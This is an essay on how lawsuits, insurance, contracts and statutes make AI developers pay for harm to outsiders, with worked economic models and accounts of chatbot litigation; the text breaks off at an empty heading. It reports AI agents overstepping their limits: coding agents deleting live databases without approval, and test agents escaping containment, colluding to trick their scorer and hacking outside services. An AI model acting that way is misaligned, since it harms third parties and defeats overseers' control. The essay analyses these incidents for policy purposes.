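# Liability, Insurance, Procurement and Regulation as Sources of AI Safety Requirements

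## Who pays when an AI system harms outsiders

AI developers have a commercial reason to spend money on safety, because they will lose buyers if their systems keep failing. But an AI system can also harm people who never bought it, and a developer that ignores the cost of that harm will spend too little on preventing it. Lawsuits, insurance, purchasing contracts and statutes are four ways to make the developer bear that cost. Where they work, safety measures become a condition of doing business.

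An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, running commands and operating other software. If a company buys an agent to help its programmers, the agent might delete the company's files, or it might break into the computers of a second company, which had no part in the purchase, and do damage there.

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a thirty-hour outage (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). The agent had been working on a routine task, and no human approved the deletion (Farrant, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, 2026). Nine months earlier, according to Fortune (2025), an agent made by Replit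 wiped records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on all changes to the live system.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform where researchers share AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

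A customer who loses files because an AI system fails can cancel the subscription, warn other buyers and move to a rival, so the failure costs the developer money even if nobody sues. An outsider harmed by the system has no subscription to cancel. Economists call this kind of harm an *externality*, a cost that falls on people who are not party to an activity, so those who decide on the activity do not count it.

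*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) divides accidents in the same way. In a *product accident*, the victims are the product's buyers or users, who can respond by not buying. In a *non-product accident*, the victims are third parties, who cannot put that pressure on the seller. Trout's example of a large product accident in AI is a coding agent that introduces a bug into its customer's core platform and causes widespread shutdowns. The non-product example is a model, still in testing, that copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The Hugging Face break-in the following July was a smaller event of this kind.

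The line between customers and outsiders is not perfectly sharp. PocketOS's customers had bought nothing from Cursor or Anthropic, and they lost reservations and records too, but they could complain to PocketOS, which could complain to its suppliers. Buying a product does not fully protect the buyer either. Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that customers who knew a product's risks perfectly would pay less for a risky one, and sellers would then take the right amount of care without any liability. But few buyers of AI agents know how likely an agent is to delete their database. Trout's review of the economic literature finds that the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further sellers' care tends to fall below the right level. It also finds that stiffer competition can reduce safety research, because a firm pays for the research up front and then recovers the cost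 over fewer sales. Still, customers have some leverage, which they use to obtain *product requirements*, while outsiders have to obtain theirs by some other route. A product requirement is a property that a developer must build into a system, or a test the system must pass, before the developer can sell it, insure it or release it lawfully.

### How much a developer will spend

The standard model of accidents makes the problem exact. Let *x* be the developer's spending on safety, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *H* the size of the harm. Society as a whole bears both the spending and the expected harm, so the best level of *x* is the one that minimises

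*x + p(x)·H*

The developer minimises only the costs that reach it:

*x + q·p(x)·H*

Here *q* is the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for, whether through damages, lost sales, premiums or fines. (Shavell uses *q* only for the probability that the injurer is held liable.) If *q* = 1, the two expressions are identical, and a developer that cares only about its own costs spends the socially optimal amount on safety. The second term disappears when *q* = 0, so safety spending only adds to the developer's costs.

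*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives a small worked example in which an accident causes a loss of 100. The last two columns below use the same figures with lower values of *q*.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society (developer's cost at *q* = 1) | Developer's cost at *q* = 0.5 | Developer's cost at *q* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
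| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | **13** | 8 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society. High care would prevent more accidents, but it would cost 3 more and reduce expected harm by only 2. A developer with *q* = 1 also chooses moderate care. Halving a developer's liability can reduce its care by more than half. A developer that expects to pay for half the harm takes no care, because its expected cost is 7.5 without care and 8 with moderate care. On these figures, moderate care becomes the less expensive choice only when *q* exceeds 0.6.

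Where spending can vary smoothly, the shortfall is more gradual. The developer spends until the last dollar cuts its own expected bill by one dollar (−*q·p′(x)·H* = 1). At that point, another dollar would still prevent 1/*q* dollars of expected harm to others, or ten dollars if *q* is one tenth. Shavell's remedy for injurers who sometimes escape liability is to multiply damages by 1/*q*, which raises the expected payment to *H*. This requires a defendant who can pay the multiplied sum.

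Ordinary markets leave *q* close to zero for outsiders. Buyers and sellers can bargain over who bears which risk, but *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), comments on that draft for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a third party has no contract with the developer through which to bargain. Developers can still face some costs when outsiders are harmed. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had investigated the break-in using 3 million hours of processor time, which infrastructure experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. An OpenAI engineer said the company was slowing down research to improve security, and the affair threatened its reputation just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Some of that computing may have come out of an existing research budget and added no expense. More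 importantly, costs like these depend on publicity. The same break-in might have cost OpenAI very little if it had hit an obscure firm and made no headlines.

Two legal rules can raise *q* for harm to outsiders. Under *strict liability*, whoever causes a harm pays for it, even if they were careful. This sets *q* at 1 if victims always sue, win and collect. Courts apply this rule mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

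Under *negligence*, the more common rule, the defendant pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Suppose a court treats moderate care as reasonable in the example above. Taking no care then costs the developer 15, because it pays for every accident. High care costs 6. Moderate care costs 3 and brings no liability, so the developer chooses it, as it would under strict liability.

Under strict liability a court needs to observe only the harm, whereas under negligence it must also work out the right level of care and find out what the defendant did. A firm can therefore avoid liability under negligence for conduct that a court cannot easily judge. Shavell's examples are how much of a risky activity a firm undertakes and its research and development. For an AI developer, those would include how many hazardous tests it runs and how much it invests in safety research. Both may matter more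 than its care in any single test.

Insurance can create *moral hazard*, the loss of incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. If a developer has full cover and pays the same premium however it behaves, liability no longer gives it a reason to be cautious. If the insurer can observe the developer's precautions and price them, the fair premium is *p(x)·H*, and the developer again minimises *x + p(x)·H*. Trout uses the term "net regulatory effect" for the case in which insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard.

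### From harm to design change

In practice, a rule raises *q* only when several other conditions hold. Somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to a particular AI system. A court, a contract or a regulator has to assign the cost to a party that can pay. That party has to have foreseen at least the kind of harm early enough to act, and a known design change has to have been capable of preventing it. If any of these conditions fails, the harm is just as large, but the developer has little reason to build differently.

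KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face, which was well placed to notice an intruder, detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself. Several days passed before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing. OpenAI then went through more than 7 billion logs and found that its agents had breached four other services. Asked whether there were more, its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered, "There could be, yeah." Anthropic searched its own records after the news broke and found three unrelated cases. OpenAI and Anthropic each held the records that revealed these further cases and had to decide to search them.

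Weil and Arnold expect that it will usually be feasible to attribute AI harms to particular systems, which they see as an advantage over climate change, where nobody can trace a given flood to a given emitter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents tracing as harder. Its example is an agent that reads a vendor's misleading page and places a harmful order. The page, the software that retrieved it, the model, the person who gave the agent authority to buy and the firm's slow review cycle all contributed. Unless someone has kept a record that connects each decision to each action, no liability rule can apportion the harm. An agent can also repeat such an error with every order until someone stops it, so *H* grows while the error goes unnoticed. The 2026 break-ins fit both views, because attribution proved possible but depended on logs that an outsider could not have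 searched.

Even when it is clear which system did the damage, it may not be clear who should pay. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The cloud provider, Railway, allowed a single command to erase a volume of data without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume. A claim for the loss could plausibly name Railway, Cursor or Anthropic, and each could blame the others.

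Some victims do not claim at all. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the full record of the agents' actions and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to building cyber defences. The requests had no legal force, and by 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither, as Constantin reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). The suits came from a public interest law group in September, as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026), and from California's attorney general in November. When the harm is smaller, there may be no suit at all. Shavell describes a harm that is certain to occur unless the injurer takes a precaution costing one hundredth as much. Because going to court would cost more than the harm, no victim sues, and so no injurer takes the precaution.

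*Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for a liability framework for agents, argues that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce from a new input, and that a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. If neither could have foreseen how the harm would happen, a court has trouble deciding whose fault it was. It is easier to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. According to the paper, that may establish that a developer owed some care, but not how to divide the blame. Strict liability avoids much of this argument in court, but it cannot make a company budget for an accident that nobody there has imagined.

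Whether a known fix existed is also disputed. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that some security researchers blamed the Hugging Face break-in on a badly configured test environment, and Delangue told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents' logs "sounds like 101". On that view, the fix was cheap and familiar. Other experts told Forlini that such events will continue because nobody can predict every move of an advanced system or every weakness it might exploit. If so, a higher *q* would still give developers a reason to run fewer dangerous tests or pay for research, but they would have no finished safeguard to install.

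### Four mechanisms

Tort suits, in which victims claim damages for a wrong done to them, raise *q* after the harm has happened, and the prospect of them raises it beforehand. Insurers turn the expected cost of those suits into a premium that the developer pays now, and they can also demand particular precautions before agreeing to cover the risk. Buyers write some part of *x* into the sales contract, and a large buyer such as a government can ask for protections that benefit other people. Statutes require *x* directly or penalize developers for leaving it out, even if no one has been harmed.

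These mechanisms depend on one another. Weil and Arnold argue that insurance does little without liability, since a company that never expects to pay for a harm has no reason to insure against it, and if a law forced it to buy cover, the premiums would no longer track the risk. They compare liability to a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for the damage they do and lets them find the cheapest way to reduce it. A tax on AI risk would be a closer equivalent, but nobody can measure that risk well enough in advance to set the rate, so developers have to be charged after the harm occurs. The main advantage of statutory duties over lawsuits is that they don't depend on a developer having enough assets to pay for the harm it might cause. But legislators or regulators have to know which precautions to require, and AI developers are often still working that out themselves.

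## Lawsuits over AI harms and the product changes they bring

A lawsuit makes a developer pay for harm only if the victim can prove every part of a claim. Suppose a man becomes delusional over months of conversation with a chatbot and then takes his own life. If his family sues the developer for negligence, it has to prove four things:

- Duty: the developer owed him reasonable care. American courts usually accept this when a company's own conduct creates a risk of physical injury. They are slower to make a company protect one person from another.
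- Breach: the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
- Causation: he would have lived if the developer had taken that care, and the link between the lapse and the death is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible.
- Damages: the family suffered a loss that courts compensate. Death and injury qualify, but courts often refuse negligence damages to a victim who has lost only money.

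If the family has an 80% chance of proving each element, and the chances are independent, it wins about 41% of the time. Negligence can still encourage developers to take care when many claims fail. In the earlier worked example, a developer that takes no care faces an expected bill of 15 if every victim wins, and 6.15 if 41% do. Moderate care costs 3 and ends the liability, so it remains the better choice until *q* falls below 0.2. Under strict liability, the threshold was 0.6. Negligence loses this advantage over strict liability if courts cannot tell careful developers from careless ones.

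The family can also sue over the product itself. A company that sells a product with a defective design is liable for the injuries that the defect causes, and bystanders can sue as well as buyers. Most American states apply a *risk-utility test*, which weighs the danger of a design against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If the alternative costs *c* more and lowers the chance of an accident from *p₀* to *p₁*, a design without it is defective when

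*c < (p₀ − p₁)·H*

In the worked example, moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, so a product without it is defective. Going from moderate to high care costs more than the further harm it would prevent, so a seller can leave it out. The cost *c* includes lost usefulness. For example, a chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide would turn away nurses, novelists and people who find it easier to confide in a machine.

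The alternative-design requirement matters most for AI safety because the claimant has to name a specific safeguard that the product lacked, such as an age check or an alert to a parent. If a jury agrees that the safeguard was reasonable, other developers learn what to build to avoid the same verdict. But a claimant can only name a safeguard that somebody knows how to make. If nobody knows how to stop a model from deceiving its users, a claimant harmed by that deception has no alternative design to propose.

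Claimants have an easier task in California, where most of the chatbot suits are. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, a claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A safer alternative design is one factor in weighing them.

### Products, speech and other people's words

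Courts have usually treated software as a service, which strict product liability does not cover, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The first important ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway of the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about its ideas or expressions.

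That line is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to a model that flatters its users, because the developer's training choices produce the flattery, while users see only words.

Conway also let a claim against Google proceed. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) explains that Google could be liable as a component maker because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and infrastructure the app needed. If other courts follow this reasoning, a company that supplies a model to app makers could not leave all the liability with them.

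Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to an account published by MTSU, a university in Tennessee. But Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive that output. The defence is therefore still open, and OpenAI faces the same dispute in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In October 2026, she asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment argument, Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

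Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, has played a smaller part in AI lawsuits than many lawyers expected. The Congressional Research Service describes it as immunity for publishing another person's content online. It protects a forum from liability for what its members post, but a chatbot composes its own replies. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that the parties argued many of the first chatbot cases on theories that do not depend on Section 230.

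Developers may be deliberately avoiding a ruling on Section 230. After ChatGPT falsely linked radio host Mark Walters to an embezzlement scheme, OpenAI defended itself under ordinary defamation law and won. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI had little reason to risk a bad ruling on Section 230 when it could win without one. Claimants also have reason to avoid Section 230, because a defective design claim concerns what the developer built rather than what anyone published.

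### The user's own act

Causation is often the hardest element to prove, because a person usually acts between the chatbot's reply and the injury. Courts have traditionally treated a deliberate act by the victim or a criminal as breaking the chain of causation, except when the defendant should have guarded against that kind of act.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian high school student who died by suicide at 16, alleged that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Those referrals could also help the family, because they suggest that OpenAI's software could detect the danger, so a design that ended the conversation or alerted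 someone would not have required new technology.

When a user harms someone else, developers can also dispute whether they had a legal duty. In the Florida State University litigation, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

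A Connecticut case raises the same question about a victim who wasn't a user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions about her, and calls her "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT" (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay 2025). Adams could not have protected herself by cancelling a subscription or reading a warning. If the estate wins, developers will have to account for harm to people who aren't their customers, even when a user inflicts it.

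Soelberg's own estate is suing separately in federal court over his suicide, in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit because of the state case. He refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue, according to the Daily Journal (2026). The two estates bring the same kinds of claims, including design defect and failure to warn, Courthouse News reported.

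Someone who alleges harm from another person's use of an AI product can sometimes get a court order before trial. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that an ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. OpenAI had already suspended the man's account, and within about a week of the woman's suit Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The order covered only this man and did not require OpenAI to find other users like him.

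### How far the cases have got

No court has yet decided after a trial that a chatbot's design was defective. In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit, along with four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available, ABC 17 News reported. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's ruling on products therefore remains one trial judge's view of the allegations, which other courts need not follow. The settlements may have been expensive, but other companies cannot tell from them which safeguard would have prevented the suits.

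On 6 November 2025, claimants filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over deaths. One of the seven, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, alleges that ChatGPT caused a 23-year-old user's mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to its GPT-4o model, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Four of the eight claimants in these suits and *Raine* argue *negligence per se*, in which breaking a safety statute itself counts as carelessness, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

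In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers all seven November suits. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the claimants' case, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Another four private suits, filed in October, are likely to join the coordinated cases, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

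Coordinating the lawsuits lets one judge settle the disputes over products and speech for all of them, but it is slow. A year after the Raines sued over GPT-4o, the court was still organising the lawyers, and OpenAI had moved on to much newer models. A verdict about a safeguard that GPT-4o lacked will still be useful if later models lack it too, but may come too late to affect how developers build the models now in training.

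State governments have also sued AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims for negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance and breaches of the state's deceptive trade practices law. The state seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability would give an executive a reason for caution that the company's insurance or assets might not remove.

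On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI separately, using a consumer protection strategy that had already won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). British Columbia had sued in September. Verdicts in New Mexico and California in March against social media companies for harm to minors had also given claimants' lawyers reason for optimism, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

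The eight states' main charge is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. A company can respond to a deception charge by promising less instead of making its product safer, so the orders the states want may matter more than the penalties. They want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates, and some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless developers can show that the models' values are aligned with human ones, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix found that Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These demands go well beyond harm to customers. But there is no accepted test of alignment, so a judge who ordered OpenAI to show it would struggle to decide whether the company had complied.

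### What developers changed, and when

Developers have added many safeguards since the first lawsuits were filed. The table lists the main ones alongside the legal and political events of the same weeks.

| Date | Lawsuit or official action | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | On the same day, the company announces pop-up messages that direct users to a suicide helpline, and tighter limits for minors |
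| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character Technologies | Within days, the company announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | On the same day, OpenAI sets out plans for better crisis handling and parental controls |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into companion chatbots, and bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction and launches parental controls |
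| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | Character Technologies announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Garcia settles | OpenAI begins a wide release of age prediction |
| August 2026 | The coordinated cases get their lead lawyers | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |

The safeguards often closely match the complaints. Garcia and the Raines alleged that chatbots had failed children in crisis, and the developers responded by adding crisis messages, parental controls and age checks. This fits the idea that lawsuits lead to product requirements.

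The order of events can't prove that lawsuits caused the safeguards that followed them. Safeguards take time to design, so work on the earliest ones must have begun before the filings. The company may have expected a suit, or brought forward an announcement to limit bad publicity. OpenAI's parental controls appeared about five weeks after the Raines sued, which is long enough to finish a feature but probably not to plan, build and test one from scratch. By then, regulators and senators were also pressing the company, and parents deciding whether to let their children use ChatGPT had read about the case.

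Character Technologies' decision to end open-ended chat for minors is better evidence, because the company gave up part of its business. The decision came a year after Garcia sued, five months after Conway refused to dismiss the case, and about two weeks after California's governor signed the chatbot law. The suit, the statute and the publicity would all have pushed the company toward that decision. Internal documents could show which of them persuaded its managers, but a settlement before trial usually keeps such documents private.

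Evidence rules affect a defendant's incentive to add safeguards during a suit. Federal courts do not let claimants use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, partly because defendants might otherwise put off repairs. California's supreme court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), reasoning that a mass producer would not risk many more injuries and lawsuits to keep evidence out of one case. The claimants in San Francisco may therefore be able to use ChatGPT's new parental controls to show that a safer design was feasible.

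All the safeguards in the table protect users. Parents and customers want them, so OpenAI had some reason to build them without any lawsuit.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a better test of whether lawsuits can protect outsiders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated it with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and took no payment from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) summarised the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was running agents on a set of hacking tasks in separate test environments. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most of the activity came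 from an unreleased internal model.

In some ways this is an easier case than *Raine*, because OpenAI ran the agents itself, so no user's decision could break the chain of causation. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test. In an August 2026 ruling on an unrelated dispute, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that under the federal hacking law a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". Techdirt pointed out that courts still have to work out which person. The law also requires intent, so it is a poor fit for an accident in a test.

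Other parts of a claim would be harder to establish. Product liability covers products that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI had not sold the internal model. Hugging Face would therefore have to prove negligence, or persuade a court to impose strict liability for testing hacking agents, as the law does for using explosives. If Hugging Face's losses were mainly staff time and lost business, a court might refuse to award damages for negligence. Hugging Face's chief executive decided not to sue.

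California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can avoid some of these problems. In his suit of 16 November 2026, he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its practices are a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. The state doesn't have to show that it lost money itself. Bonta alleges that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also alleges that OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 losses of control during testing, and had ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping.

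Some public evidence supports the claim that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI disclosed at a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, as Greenblatt notes. METR and Redwood did not check that disclosure, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well its safeguards worked. Their findings therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Bonta will need OpenAI's internal records to prove that it did not, and he alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

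The complaint identifies precautions OpenAI could have taken. According to Smalley, Bonta alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. With existing methods, OpenAI could keep more of them in place, isolate the tests properly and monitor the agents. But removing safeguards may sometimes be necessary to measure what a model can do, so a court would have to weigh the value of the test against the danger, much as it would in a design case.

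OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. It also says it has strengthened safeguards across its research systems, notified the affected organisations and published a technical report. It had published an account by late August, before anyone sued. Fear of a lawsuit may have encouraged that openness, but so may embarrassment or alarm at what had happened.

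Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, far less than OpenAI reportedly spent on computing for its investigation. If the court instead counted every person OpenAI misled, the total could be much larger. Boone reported that Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An order about testing would be the first product requirement to come from a lawsuit over harm an AI agent did to outsiders.

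It is uncertain whether he can get it through nuisance law. California's courts have used nuisance law to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it did not want judges to regulate products in this way. OpenAI can similarly argue that judges should not use nuisance law to regulate AI research.

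### The European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will apply a stricter rule to software. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it online. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside a commercial activity. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

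A claimant under the new directive has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release, and a developer stays responsible for defects that arise later while it controls the product's updates. The claimant does not need to propose an alternative design, so a judgment may give other developers less guidance about what to build.

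The directive also addresses the evidence problem that has held up the American cases. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose what it knows. If the developer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A developer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence in some cases.

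Member states have until 9 December to write these rules into national law. The German cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so in a state that misses the deadline, a victim cannot rely on the new rules directly against a developer.

Even if fully adopted, the directive would do little for a company like Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim, and they can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. The directive excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the data is also used privately. It also applies only to products that have reached the market or entered service, so it doesn't cover a model that escapes during internal testing.

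The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped more. It covered claims based on fault, including claims by businesses. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company attacked by an escaped agent will have to prove fault and causation under its own country's ordinary law.

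## Harms too large for any developer to pay for

The worst accidents that AI researchers worry about would cost far more than any developer owns. A court could hold the developer liable for all of the harm, and the victims would still collect only a fraction of the damages. Lawyers call a defendant *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. A judgment-proof developer also has less reason to take precautions, because it can lose only what it owns and gains nothing by preventing harm beyond that amount.

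Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Let *W* be everything a developer could lose. As before, *x* is its safety spending, *p(x)* the chance of an accident and *H* the harm. Under strict liability the developer minimises

*x + p(x)·min(H, W)*

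where min(*H*, *W*) is the smaller of the two amounts. If *W* is larger, the developer faces the same sum as society. If *H* is larger, it drops out of the calculation, and a company with $100 billion to lose spends as much to prevent a $200 billion disaster as it would to prevent an equally likely $10 trillion one. In the notation used earlier, *q* has fallen to *W/H*, and multiplying the damages by 1/*q* cannot raise it.

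Suppose that a developer which spends nothing on safety has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that spending reduces the chance along the curve

*p(x) = 1% · e^(−x/k)*, with *k* = $100 million

In this model, each extra $100 million (*k*) spent on safety removes about 63% of the remaining risk. If the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm (*H*), the developer should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. The probability of catastrophe, *p(x)*, is then *k/H*, or 0.01%, and reaching it takes about $460 million. A developer with only $100 billion to lose (*W*) stops when *p(x)* is *k/W*, or 0.1%. It spends about $230 million, half the right amount, and leaves ten times the risk.

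| What the developer can lose | Safety spending | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or less | $0 | 1% | $10 billion |
| $20 billion | $69 million | 0.5% | $5 billion |
| $100 billion | $230 million | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| $500 billion | $391 million | 0.02% | $200 million |
| $1 trillion or more | $460 million | 0.01% | $100 million |

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any curve of this shape. As long as the developer spends anything, halving *W* doubles the remaining risk.

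A negligence rule can do better than strict liability. Suppose a court treats $460 million of safety spending as reasonable care, so a developer that spends that much owes nothing after an accident. A developer with $400 billion at stake would spend the $460 million, because choosing its own lower level of care would have an expected cost of about $469 million. Under strict liability it would spend only $369 million. But a developer with $100 billion at stake would save money by being negligent, because its expected cost would be $330 million, made up of $230 million in safety spending and a 0.1% chance of losing everything. In this example, a negligence rule produces the right amount of care once *W* passes about $370 billion, while strict liability needs the full $1 trillion. This advantage depends on a court knowing what $460 million of reasonable care consists of, which nobody knows for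 the most dangerous AI systems.

Limited assets also encourage companies to take on projects they should not undertake. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In the AI example, the developer with $100 billion will build any system it expects to earn more than $330 million, even though the cost to society, including the full expected harm, is $1.23 billion.

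For the same reason, a company with too few assets has little interest in liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear. Some proposals would therefore make cover compulsory.

A company also partly controls *W*. A developer could put its riskiest training runs in a subsidiary that owns very little, and courts rarely let a subsidiary's victims claim the parent's assets. But a company can't lose in court the money it has already spent on safety, which makes safety slightly cheaper. Trout notes that this discount hardly matters when accidents are unlikely. In the example it is worth about $230,000.

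### Which developers could pay

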